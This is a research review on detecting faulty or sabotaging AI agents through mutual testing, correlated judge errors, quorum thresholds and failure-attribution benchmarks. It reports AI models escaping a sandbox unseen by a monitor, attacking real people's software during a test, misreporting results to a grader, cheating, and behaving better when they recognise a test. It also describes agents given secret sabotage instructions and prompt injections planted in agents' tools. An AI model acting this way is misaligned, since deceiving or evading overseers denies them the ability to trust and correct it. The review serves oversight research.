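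If sound members can make mistakes, we can no longer expect a guarantee of finding every faulty member. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) points out that a system with unreliable tests is unlikely to meet the strict definition of diagnosability for even one fault. The paper replaces that definition with a bound on how many members a method misclassifies.

The calculation is weakest in its assumption about faulty testers. A broken processor may answer at random, but a saboteur will choose the verdicts that make the wrong list look most probable.

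### Mistakes that are independent

Alon and colleagues left open what happens if sound members err at a fixed rate, independently each time, while faulty members can still say anything. Alweiss (2019), in *Noisy Corruption Detection*, answered this for expanders by having the reader repeat each question and take the majority answer. If a tester is right 80% of the time, the majority of 13 answers is right 99% of the time. If the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the group's size, the sound testers' majority answers are probably all correct. The reader can then use the original method, even if sound members outnumber faulty ones by only one.

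Alweiss also proved that when the sound majority is this small, the reader can't succeed with substantially fewer questions. Faulty members can lie exactly as often as sound members tell the truth. With too few questions, some members are connected to the rest only by answers that are effectively random. The reader may be able to sort the others into two camps, but can do little better than chance at guessing which camp belongs to the majority.

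A clearer majority greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If 51% of a large, sufficiently well-connected group is sound, a fixed number of questions per link is enough, and the reader will probably misclassify at most 6% of the group. Alweiss's method for this case could take impractically long to compute, though he conjectures that a fast method exists.

Repeating a question helps only if each answer is independent of the others. If an AI agent has misunderstood a rule, asking it 13 times will probably produce the same mistake each time. The alternative is to ask different testers.

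Suppose five sound members test each member of a group of 20, one of whom is faulty. Each verdict is right 80% of the time, and mistakes are independent. At least three of the five are right about 94% of the time, so a majority vote will probably catch the faulty member. But each of the 19 innocent members has a 6% chance of being wrongly convicted. The chance that all 19 avoid this is 0.942 to the power 19, or 32%, so there is a 68% chance of at least one false conviction. On average, the votes convict 1.1 innocent members, so slightly more than half of all convictions are wrong.

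Requiring more accusations protects the innocent but lets the faulty member escape more often:

| Accusations required | Chance of convicting the faulty member | Chance of convicting at least one innocent member |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 12% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.6% |

More testers improve both figures. With 17 testers per member and a simple majority, the chance of any false conviction falls below 5%, and the faulty member almost never escapes conviction. But in a group of 20, this requires each member to be tested by nearly all the others.

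If the five testers of each member always make the same mistakes, their votes are always unanimous but right only 80% of the time, and the chance of convicting at least one innocent member rises to 99%. Requiring unanimity doesn't change that chance, and neither does adding testers who make the same mistakes.

### Why shared mistakes set the limit

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains the appeal of large panels. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, approaching certainty. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still do better than the average voter when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough.

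Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss from correlated errors with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent voters. This number can't exceed 1/φ, however many voters there are. At a correlation of 0.4, a thousand voters carry less information than 2.5 independent ones.

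The table shows how shared mistakes can affect accuracy. Each tester is right 80% of the time. All testers return the same verdict in a fraction of cases equal to the correlation between their errors, and they judge independently in the rest.

| Correlation | Independent votes that five testers are worth | Accuracy of five testers' majority | Highest accuracy with any number of testers |
|---|---|---|---|
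| 0 | 5 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 91% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 89% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 86% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |

Correlation alone doesn't determine a majority's accuracy, because errors can overlap in different ways. Suppose three testers are each wrong 20% of the time, but always exactly two at a time, with each pair wrong together in 10% of cases. The correlation between any two testers' errors is 0.375, and the majority is wrong 30% of the time, more often than a single tester. If the testers have the same error rate and correlation because they sometimes all judge alike, as in the table, the majority is wrong only 14% of the time. All three are then wrong together in 8% of all cases, which never happens when they err in pairs.

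Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. Independent mistakes tend to produce verdicts that no short list of faulty members can explain, which is a sign that something is wrong. But if six sound members share a misconception and all wrongly accuse the seventh, a single faulty member would fully explain their verdicts. Six testers who are each right 80% of the time would all wrongly accuse a given sound member about once in 16,000 cases if they err independently, and once in five if they always err together.

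### How often language models make the same mistake

Different language models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models with no obvious connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any link.

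Shared mistakes weaken testing because a tester will pass an error it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, models less accurate than the marker got inflated scores.

Accurate models often agree simply because they are often right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with the measure (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is that of two independent models as accurate as the pair being compared. The measure is 0 for independent models and positive for models that agree more than independent ones would. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Across 130 models, the measure rose with accuracy, even between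 models from different developers. Nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after adjusting for those models' accuracy.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. Ten small open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Mixing companies hardly helped, since leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Google models.

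Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the labels. When a label is wrong, all the judges that choose the better response appear to err together. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and three judges are each right 96% of the time, with independent errors. They would score about 92% against those labels, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges. But those judges made so many errors of their own that a few bad labels could not make much difference. For the strongest models, the correlation of 0.56 may be a considerable overestimate.

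Kohli's experiment has a similar weakness. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and some of the sentences had divided the annotators. The panel was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member, whereas Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected total of less than one for independent judges. When the panel was unanimous, it was still right only 91% of the time.

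Models also share errors on tasks with less subjective answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 91%, although at least one model was right on 98%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Surprising events alone may not explain this difference, since they also make human forecasters wrong together.

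Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but doesn't always make the vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a separate set of safety questions, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71%.

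None of these experiments asked models to find a misbehaving colleague, so the correlations may differ for that task. Still, the results make it a poor default to assume that agents err independently. Before trusting its agents' agreement, a team would need to measure how often they make the same errors on cases with known answers.

### Agents that follow every rule and approve the wrong thing

Shared mistakes can also defeat systems designed to withstand sabotage. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of AI agents voting on whether to let a read-only service account change a live system. Each agent proves its identity, examines the same evidence, votes once and signs its vote. Enough agents approve, and the change breaches a boundary meant to isolate the system. No agent lied or broke the voting rules, so they all count as "honest" in the paper's sense, even though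 the decision was wrong.

He and Yu consider *N* agents and a rule that a proposal passes if at least *q* approve. They use three further quantities:

- *f* is the largest number of agents that may break the rules in any way, including by colluding.
- *e* is the largest number of rule-following agents expected to approve the same invalid proposal. The true number may exceed *e* only with some small, stated probability.
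- *u* is the largest number of rule-following agents expected to withhold support from a valid proposal, for example by rejecting it or timing out, again with a small chance of more.

The approval threshold has to meet three conditions:

- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that rule breakers and mistaken agents together can't pass an invalid proposal.
- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two conflicting proposals can't both pass. Any two groups of *q* agents share at least 2*q* − *N* members, and at least one of those follows the rules and won't approve both.
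- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a valid proposal can pass even if the rule breakers refuse to vote.

A suitable threshold can exist only if *N* > 2*f* + *e* + *u* and *N* > 3*f* + 2*u*. If rule-following agents never make mistakes, *e* and *u* are zero, and the two conditions reduce to the familiar requirement that fewer than a third of the members are faulty.

He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented figures for seven agents, one of which may break the rules. If the seven are copies of one model, with *e* at 5 and *u* at 2, an invalid proposal can get six approvals, so the threshold must be seven. But a valid proposal is guaranteed only four, so no threshold works. If the agents are more varied, with *e* at 2 and *u* at 1, a threshold of five meets all three conditions. Treating mistaken agents as rule breakers would also be safe, but would require at least ten agents instead of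 seven.

In the inequalities, an extra agent raises *N* by one, which gives the group more room for error if *e* and *u* stay the same. But if that agent would approve the same invalid proposals as the others, *e* also rises by one and the gain disappears. He and Yu prove a related result: if a misconception would lead enough copies of a model to approve an invalid proposal that their votes alone would pass it, the risk of passing it is at least the probability of that misconception. Adding more copies can't reduce this risk as long as the copies can still reach the threshold.

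Kohli's panel provides a rough test of the condition. If invalid proposals fooled its nine judges as often as the sentences did, and every mistake were a wrongful approval, even a rule requiring all nine approvals would pass 5.1% of invalid proposals. For a risk of 5% or less, *e* would have to be 9, so no threshold could work, even with no rule breakers. The panel would fail the condition despite drawing on seven model families, while independent judges with the same error rates would easily meet it at a high threshold.

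The average correlation isn't enough to calculate *e*. In the earlier example of three testers, the same correlation could mean that all three were wrong together in 8% of cases or in none. He and Yu therefore require teams to estimate *e* directly, by testing the whole group on cases with known answers. This takes many trials when the acceptable risk is small. If a group passes no invalid proposals in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. An attacker can also look for the rare cases that fool everyone, and any change of model can make the estimate outdated.

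He and Yu also prove that counting votes cannot guarantee a valid decision unless there is some limit on shared errors or some evidence beyond the votes. The same votes could come from agents that are all right or all wrong. In their example, a short program that checks whether the new permission crosses the boundary would be more useful than another vote.

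## How accurately can one AI agent judge another?

The earlier examples assumed testers that are right 80% of the time. Researchers have measured accuracy in some real cases, mostly by giving an AI model the log of a team's failed task and asking which agent was to blame. On the first benchmark for this, the best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. A 2026 method scores 69% on part of the same benchmark, but that part has only 42 logs, and the method does less well on a larger test.

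### Naming the agent that caused a failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) named the problem "automated failure attribution" and introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure it. The benchmark contains 184 logs of teams that failed to answer a practical question. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled the team for that particular question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

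An agent counts as responsible for a failure if correcting one of its actions would have led to success. If several actions qualify, the agent that took the earliest one is responsible. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

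An AI judge that disagrees with a benchmark's label may still have found a real mistake. *Who Broke the System?* describes a log in which a user wanted an estimate of the earnings from collecting bottles. One agent spent four steps failing to find bottle prices on Wikipedia. Another agent, whose job was to check the work, then used an assumed price, and the final answer was wrong. The benchmark lists the checker as the agent at fault, though one could reasonably blame the agent that never found the price.

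Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log, either all at once or one step at a time until it noticed an error. These are its scores when it didn't know the correct answer to the team's question:

| | Automatically assembled teams | Five-agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent, guessing at random | 29% | 12% |
| Right agent, reading the whole log | 51% | 53% |
| Right step, guessing at random | 19% | 4% |
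| Right step, reading the whole log | 14% | 4% |
| Right step, reading one step at a time | 15% | 9% |

(The 12% looks too low, since picking one of five agents at random should be right 20% of the time.) Knowing the correct answer to the question raised the agent scores by only two or three points.

GPT-4o often named the right agent without finding the mistake. Mutual testing needs only a verdict on the agent, but a judge that misses the mistake may be relying on something other than the evidence. The web-browsing agent is the most frequent culprit in the five-agent logs, so a judge that simply tends to suspect it will often be right.

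### AgentLocate

*Who Broke the System?* presents a method called AgentLocate, which trains a judge on the opinions of other judges:

1. A model acting as the judge reads a failed log and names an agent and a step.
2. Three evaluators, normally the same model with different instructions, read the log and the judge's answer. Each names an agent and a step of its own, gives reasons, and states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
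3. The method adds up the confidence behind each answer and takes the one with the highest total.
4. It then trains the judge further on the logs, the evaluators' answers and their reasons.
5. The retrained judge examines new logs alone.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both judge and evaluators, the method named the right agent this often:

| | Automatically assembled teams | Five-agent team |
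|---|---|---|
| Judge before training | 38% | 29% |
| Evaluators' vote | 52% | 46% |
| Judge trained on the human labels | 55% | 50% |
| Judge trained on the evaluators' opinions | 69% | 63% |

Surprisingly, the evaluators' opinions were better training material than the human labels. The paper explains that a model learns little about a long log from a bare label, whereas the evaluators also give reasons. That may be right, but the difference between 55% and 69% is only six logs out of 42. With so few logs, the judge's true accuracy could be from about 54% to 81%. The score fell from 69% with three evaluators to 52% with five, then rose to 67% with seven, which looks more like chance than a real effect.

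Aegis-Bench is probably a better guide. Its logs come from teams in which researchers deliberately inserted errors. In a test on 600 of these logs, AgentLocate named a guilty agent in 45–61% of them, depending on the model and on how it read the log. Current models are far ahead of all these judges and may well do better, though a stronger model isn't certain to help much. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues also gave the five-agent logs to two models built for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek R1 scored 57% and OpenAI's o1 41%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o.

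According to *Who Broke the System?*, judges often wrongly blame agents that retrieve information or check the final result, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. Four of the five methods it compared wrongly blamed the web-browsing agent more often than any other in the five-agent team. If AI testers make the same mistake, all of them could accuse an agent that is working correctly but received bad material from another agent, and a majority vote would not protect it.

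### Agents that hide their intent

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate sabotage, rather than accidental failures like those in Who&When. They gave one randomly chosen member of each team secret instructions to spoil the work while seeming helpful. Some saboteurs argued for a defensible but inferior answer, while others gradually changed the question, presented invented facts as common knowledge, or wasted time on needless detail. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

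In teams of equals, sabotage that changed the question cut the success rate on programming tasks from 84% to 51%. Sabotage that wasted time hardly affected accuracy on most tasks, but it increased the amount of text the team processed by 45–68%.

Xie and colleagues built AgentXposed to catch the saboteurs. A judge model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty and conscientiousness. It bases the first scores on the agent's role and early messages, and updates them as the discussion goes on. If an agent's scores shift by more than one point on average, the judge questions it, adapting to its answers, and scores it again. The judge decides whom to accuse based on the size of the shift.

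The ranges below cover teams with a coordinator, teams with several layers and teams of equals, all working on multiple-choice questions.

| Type of sabotage | Saboteurs caught | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for an inferior answer | 74–78% | 81–84% |
| Changing the question | 66–70% | 77–79% |
| Inventing facts | 66–68% | 77–79% |
| Wasting time | 56–64% | 75–78% |

Saboteurs that made no effort to hide were easier to catch, with detection rates as high as 95%.

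The share of accusations that are correct depends on how common saboteurs are, so it is a poor guide to a team where they are rare. A more useful figure is the chance that the judge accuses a given sound agent. Xie and colleagues don't report it, but it can be estimated from their percentages, which are all consistent with 80 saboteurs for each combination of sabotage and team type. That would mean the judge caught 45 to 62 of the 80 and wrongly accused 12 to 16 sound agents. Those wrongly accused would be about 8–10% of the sound agents if there were two for each saboteur, or 4–5% if there were four.

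Suppose a judge catches 70% of saboteurs and accuses 8% of innocent agents. If one agent in three is a saboteur, about four accusations in five are correct. If only one agent in a hundred is a saboteur, about one accusation in twelve is correct.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *PropGuard* tested AgentXposed on teams in which an attacker had planted instructions in an agent's prompt, memory or tools. In teams arranged as a chain, AgentXposed reduced the success rate of planted prompts from 52% to 43% on one set of questions, but on mathematics the rate rose from 25% to 38%. PropGuard's own method reduced the two rates to 16% and 8%. It examines what each agent received as well as what it wrote, and traces suspicious content back to where it entered the team, which should help it avoid blaming one agent for another's mistake. However, the method was trained on simulated attacks whose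 path was known, and a lower attack success rate doesn't show how often it accused the right agent.

More capable models may also be harder to judge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In its technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

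A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes an experiment in which AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

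A judge has more evidence when it can read a suspect's written reasoning, but models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could solve only problems that would take such a student six minutes.

A judge can also miss a fault because nobody shows it the right log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 logs and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of logs that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million logs for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. The second search found the same four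 incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a method that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about one time in sixteen.

### Questioning a suspect

Questioning an agent could reveal things that a log doesn't contain. AgentXposed uses questioning, but Xie and colleagues report scores only for the whole procedure, so it's unclear how much the questions contribute.

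An AISI investigation found that a model's actions can contradict what it says when questioned. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. While attacking, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

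An interrogator who asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was harmful would therefore have got a correct answer but learned little about how the model would act. Putting the suspect in a similar situation and watching what it does, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, would probably be more useful.

A suspect's own account can also lead a judge to dismiss good evidence. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes checking runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader, but the grader was right, and Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code. An AI judge that trusts another agent's explanation too much could make the same mistake.

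Comparing a model's reasoning with its final statements may help expose misleading statements. AISI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was much more likely than Opus 4.6 to make statements that were misleading given its own reasoning. A tester that sees only the messages an agent sends to other agents would miss this discrepancy.

### Do faults show under test?

Many AI agents misbehave in tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs of the July test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. But leading models now recognise tests very often, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual.

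AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations put a model in an invented situation where it could do harm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research.

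In 96% of cases, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in these tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, whether it acted differently as a result, or whether it can tell tests from real work. If it considered the possibility just as often in ordinary use, doing so would not help it to behave well only when tested.

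To learn whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested. In a task that offered a chance to cheat, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.2, fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

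Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, the blogger akulakov describes how Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Mythos Preview associated with recognising tests. The model then became slightly but consistently more deceptive and more willing to help with misuse.

The published evidence for Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined logs from Anthropic's behavioural tests. It linked the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice the model made in 43% of the logs, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

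Mythos 5's belief that its targets were simulated didn't stop it from attacking them, and may have made the attack seem acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour is less trustworthy when the model thinks it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, decided it could learn little about the alignment of early versions of Opus 4.6 without many more experiments, because those versions recognised its tests so often.

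The same asymmetry appears in the theory of intermittent faults, where an accusation is still reliable but an approval no longer is. This asymmetry also makes progress hard to measure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The reason might be better training or better recognition of tests.

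### Putting the rates into the theory

With these rates, it is possible to estimate how many faulty members a group could tolerate if a reader simply counts accusations. Three rates matter:

- *s* is the share of tests in which a faulty member misbehaves.
- *c* is the chance that a sound tester accuses a member that misbehaves in front of it.
- *r* is the chance that a sound tester accuses a member that behaves well.

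A sound tester accuses faulty members more often than sound ones, by a margin of *d* = *s*(*c* − *r*). This margin replaces *q*, the chance that a sound tester catches a faulty member, in the earlier limit for intermittent faults. So if faulty testers always lie, counting accusations works only when faulty members make up less than *d*/(1 + *d*) of the group.

Suppose *c* is 70% and *r* is 8%, roughly as in the sabotage experiments. The table combines these with Fable 5.2's cheating rates. The figures come from different models and tasks, so the results are only an illustration.

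| Share of tests in which a faulty member misbehaves | Faulty members must be fewer than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38% |
| 34%, as for Fable 5.2 normally | 17% |
| 7%, as for Fable 5.2 when told about the benchmark | 4% |

Testers' mistakes alone lower the limit on faulty members from half the group to 38%. Faulty members that recognise when they are being tested could lower it much further, because most tests of them would then show no misbehaviour. Even below these limits, each member needs many testers whose mistakes are independent.

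The failure attribution scores fit this calculation less well, because the judge has to choose one culprit. For the five-agent team, AgentLocate's 63% means it missed the responsible agent in about 38% of logs and blamed each of the other four in about 9%, on average. Every log in Who&When records a failure, and the instructions require the judge to name an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a judge would accuse an agent when the team had done nothing wrong, which would be the situation for most verdicts in a team that usually works well.

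The AISI monitoring figures show that a monitor can miss many escapes, but they don't include its false alarm rate, so nobody can tell whether making it more suspicious would help. Estimating the chance that several testers wrongly accuse the same well-behaved agent would also require each tester's verdict on the same cases. A team could collect all this data by planting a known saboteur in some runs but not others, and recording each tester's verdict before it sees the others'.

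## What happens when AI agents examine their own group?

AI agents investigating a failure in their own team can identify the culprit better than a single outside judge if each votes without seeing the others' opinions. Letting them share opinions first often makes the result worse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found this with POIROT, their protocol in which the agents that did the work look for the culprit among themselves. Their experiment is the closest existing one to the mutual testing of the PMC model, although its culprits had no reason to lie.

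The first version of the paper compared only the complete protocol with the judge, and attributed part of the protocol's advantage to agents questioning their peers. The current version tests the steps separately and shows that the advantage comes from the independent votes, and that the questioning adds little or does harm.

### How POIROT works

The protocol has five phases:

1. A model reads a description of the system and lists everything that could be at fault. The list includes every agent, and may also include equipment, software, data sources and people.
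2. Each agent rereads the parts of the session log that it took part in. It then writes an assessment of its own conduct and its colleagues', with evidence, and names any suspects.
3. Each agent receives a summary of all the assessments and questions its peers. It can approach any of them, but has to vote after at most eight calls to its model.
4. Each agent votes in private, marking every item on the list that it thinks caused the failure. It may mark several or none.
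5. A tally adds up the votes and ranks the suspects. The researchers tell it how many culprits there are, and it takes that many from the top.

A vote is like one row in the earlier tables of verdicts, with a 1 for each agent the voter suspects and a 0 for everyone else. But a 0 here can also mean that the voter saw no evidence either way, since it has only part of the log. Under the instructions, agents may answer that they found nothing, and they should name the agent that introduced a fault, not the colleagues who passed it on.

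For comparison, a single outside judge reads the whole log at once and names the culprits. An answer counts as correct only if it names every culprit and no one else.

The researchers used three test beds. The first is Who&When, the collection of failure logs by Zhang and colleagues, from which they took 121 cases with small teams. The other two make up a new benchmark called BLAME, in which the researchers planted the faults themselves:

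- RehabTeam has three agents, a doctor, a head of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist, who plan exoskeleton therapy for children with cerebral palsy. The list of possible culprits has seven items. The researchers planted faults in the three agents, a sensor and a child's parent, first one at a time, then in nine different pairs, and finally in all five at once. They ran each of these 15 scenarios ten times.
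- TradingAgents has twelve agents who analyse a share and decide whether to buy it. The list has 15 items. Each session has one faulty agent out of a possible six, with 17 sessions for each. In one scenario the News Analyst invents a corporate scandal. In another, the Safe Analyst, whose job is to urge caution, argues for the largest possible investment.

All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or one of two open models that OpenAI released in 2025, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026.

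### Adding one step at a time

To find out which phase accounted for the results, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had the agents vote under four conditions. In the first, an agent saw only its part of the log. In the second it also had its own written assessment, in the third it had everyone's assessments, and in the fourth it could question its peers as well. For Who&When and the trading system, they reran only the vote, so the sessions and written assessments were the same each time.

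The table shows how often the result was exactly right on the two BLAME systems.

| Team and model | Single judge | Log only | Own assessment | Everyone's assessments | Full protocol with questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, DeepSeek | 54% | 83% | 85% | 36% | 67% |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 33% | 67% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 40% | 37% | 67% | 54% | 50% |
| Rehabilitation, DeepSeek | 17% | 32% | 63% | 58% | 42% |
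| Rehabilitation, GPT-OSS 120B | 32% | 41% | 47% | 45% | 29% |
| Rehabilitation, GPT-OSS 20B | 13% | 29% | 31% | 32% | 19% |

When agents voted using only their own assessments, they beat the single judge in all six of these rows and with all three models on Who&When. On the trading system with DeepSeek, for example, they were right 85.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the judge.

Questioning never gave a significant improvement over these independent votes. The full protocol was 12 to 35 points less accurate on the two BLAME systems and 1 to 6 points more accurate on Who&When, though that gain could be chance. On the trading system, the protocol also used 78 to 111 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as the single judge.

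Writing an assessment before voting helped on both BLAME systems but lowered scores on Who&When by one to four points. On the trading system, the largest gain was with GPT-OSS 20B, where nearly half of all votes changed from naming suspects to naming nobody. Many of those votes had included the real culprit, but accuracy still rose from 37% to 67%, apparently because the agents had also been naming so many innocent suspects.

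### How twelve agents came to accuse the wrong one

The largest drops in the table come from herding, in which members converge on one suspect because they have seen each other's opinions. On the trading system, sharing the assessments caused a 49-point drop with both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B.

In all 17 DeepSeek sessions where the News Analyst invented a scandal, the agents' independent votes correctly identified it as the culprit. After the agents read each other's assessments, the tally picked the News Analyst in only one session and the Fundamentals Analyst, which reports on the company's finances, in the other 16. Much the same happened when the culprit was the Safe Analyst or the Risk Manager. With GPT-OSS 120B, the agents usually converged on the Market Analyst instead.

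Agents kept their own suspect and added the one everyone was mentioning. With either model, only about 1% of votes dropped the real culprit at this step. With GPT-OSS 120B, 48% of votes added the real culprit, but 82% added an innocent agent.

The summary they read may have encouraged this herding. Its "cross-agent consensus" section listed every suspect named by more than one agent, along with the number and names of the accusers. A summary that gave only the evidence might cause less herding.

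Some of the loss may also come from how the tally handles ties. A vote for two suspects counts equally for both, so if all twelve agents name the same pair, the two suspects tie. With DeepSeek, the agents voted unanimously at this step in 55% of sessions, and in four of the six scenarios they typically named the real culprit and the Fundamentals Analyst. The Fundamentals Analyst, second on the list of possible culprits, beat nearly every culprit below it but never the Market Analyst, which is first. Breaking ties by list order would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, a person looking at the votes would often have seen two suspects, one of them guilty, which is much more useful than the wrong name alone.

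Questioning then reversed part of the damage. With DeepSeek, accuracy on the trading system rose from 36% to 67%, even though individual votes got worse. The average vote named 3.1 suspects instead of 2.0, and 72% of votes moved further from the truth. But mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote when voters don't share them, and the agents no longer all added the same innocent agent. The share of unanimous sessions fell from 55% to 1%.

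The smaller teams had little herding to correct. Reading everyone's assessments changed accuracy by at most about five points in either direction. On the rehabilitation team, questioning then lowered accuracy by another 13 to 16 points.

### How the experiment compares with the theory

When one member out of twelve was faulty, POIROT's independent votes were right in 67–85% of sessions. In the PMC model, the diagnosis would be certain because all eleven sound members would accuse the faulty one.

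Many of the remaining errors occurred when the Bull Researcher, which was supposed to make the best case for buying the share, undermined that case while still calling it bullish. Agents voting independently identified it as the culprit in at most 4 of 17 sessions, whichever model they ran on, but the agents running on DeepSeek identified the other five culprits every time. When agents share a model and all miss the same fault, a vote among them can't correct the error.

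The researchers also used the exact number of culprits in the tally, though the theory requires only an upper limit. They didn't give the single judge this number. If the judge named the real culprit and one innocent agent, its answer counted as wrong, but an agent could make the same mistake in its vote without making the tally wrong. With DeepSeek on the trading system, only 35% of the independent votes were exactly right, compared with 54% of the judge's answers, yet the tally was right 85% of the time. Some of that gain must come from pooling what different agents noticed, and some may come from knowing how many names to take. Giving the judge the same number would show how much.

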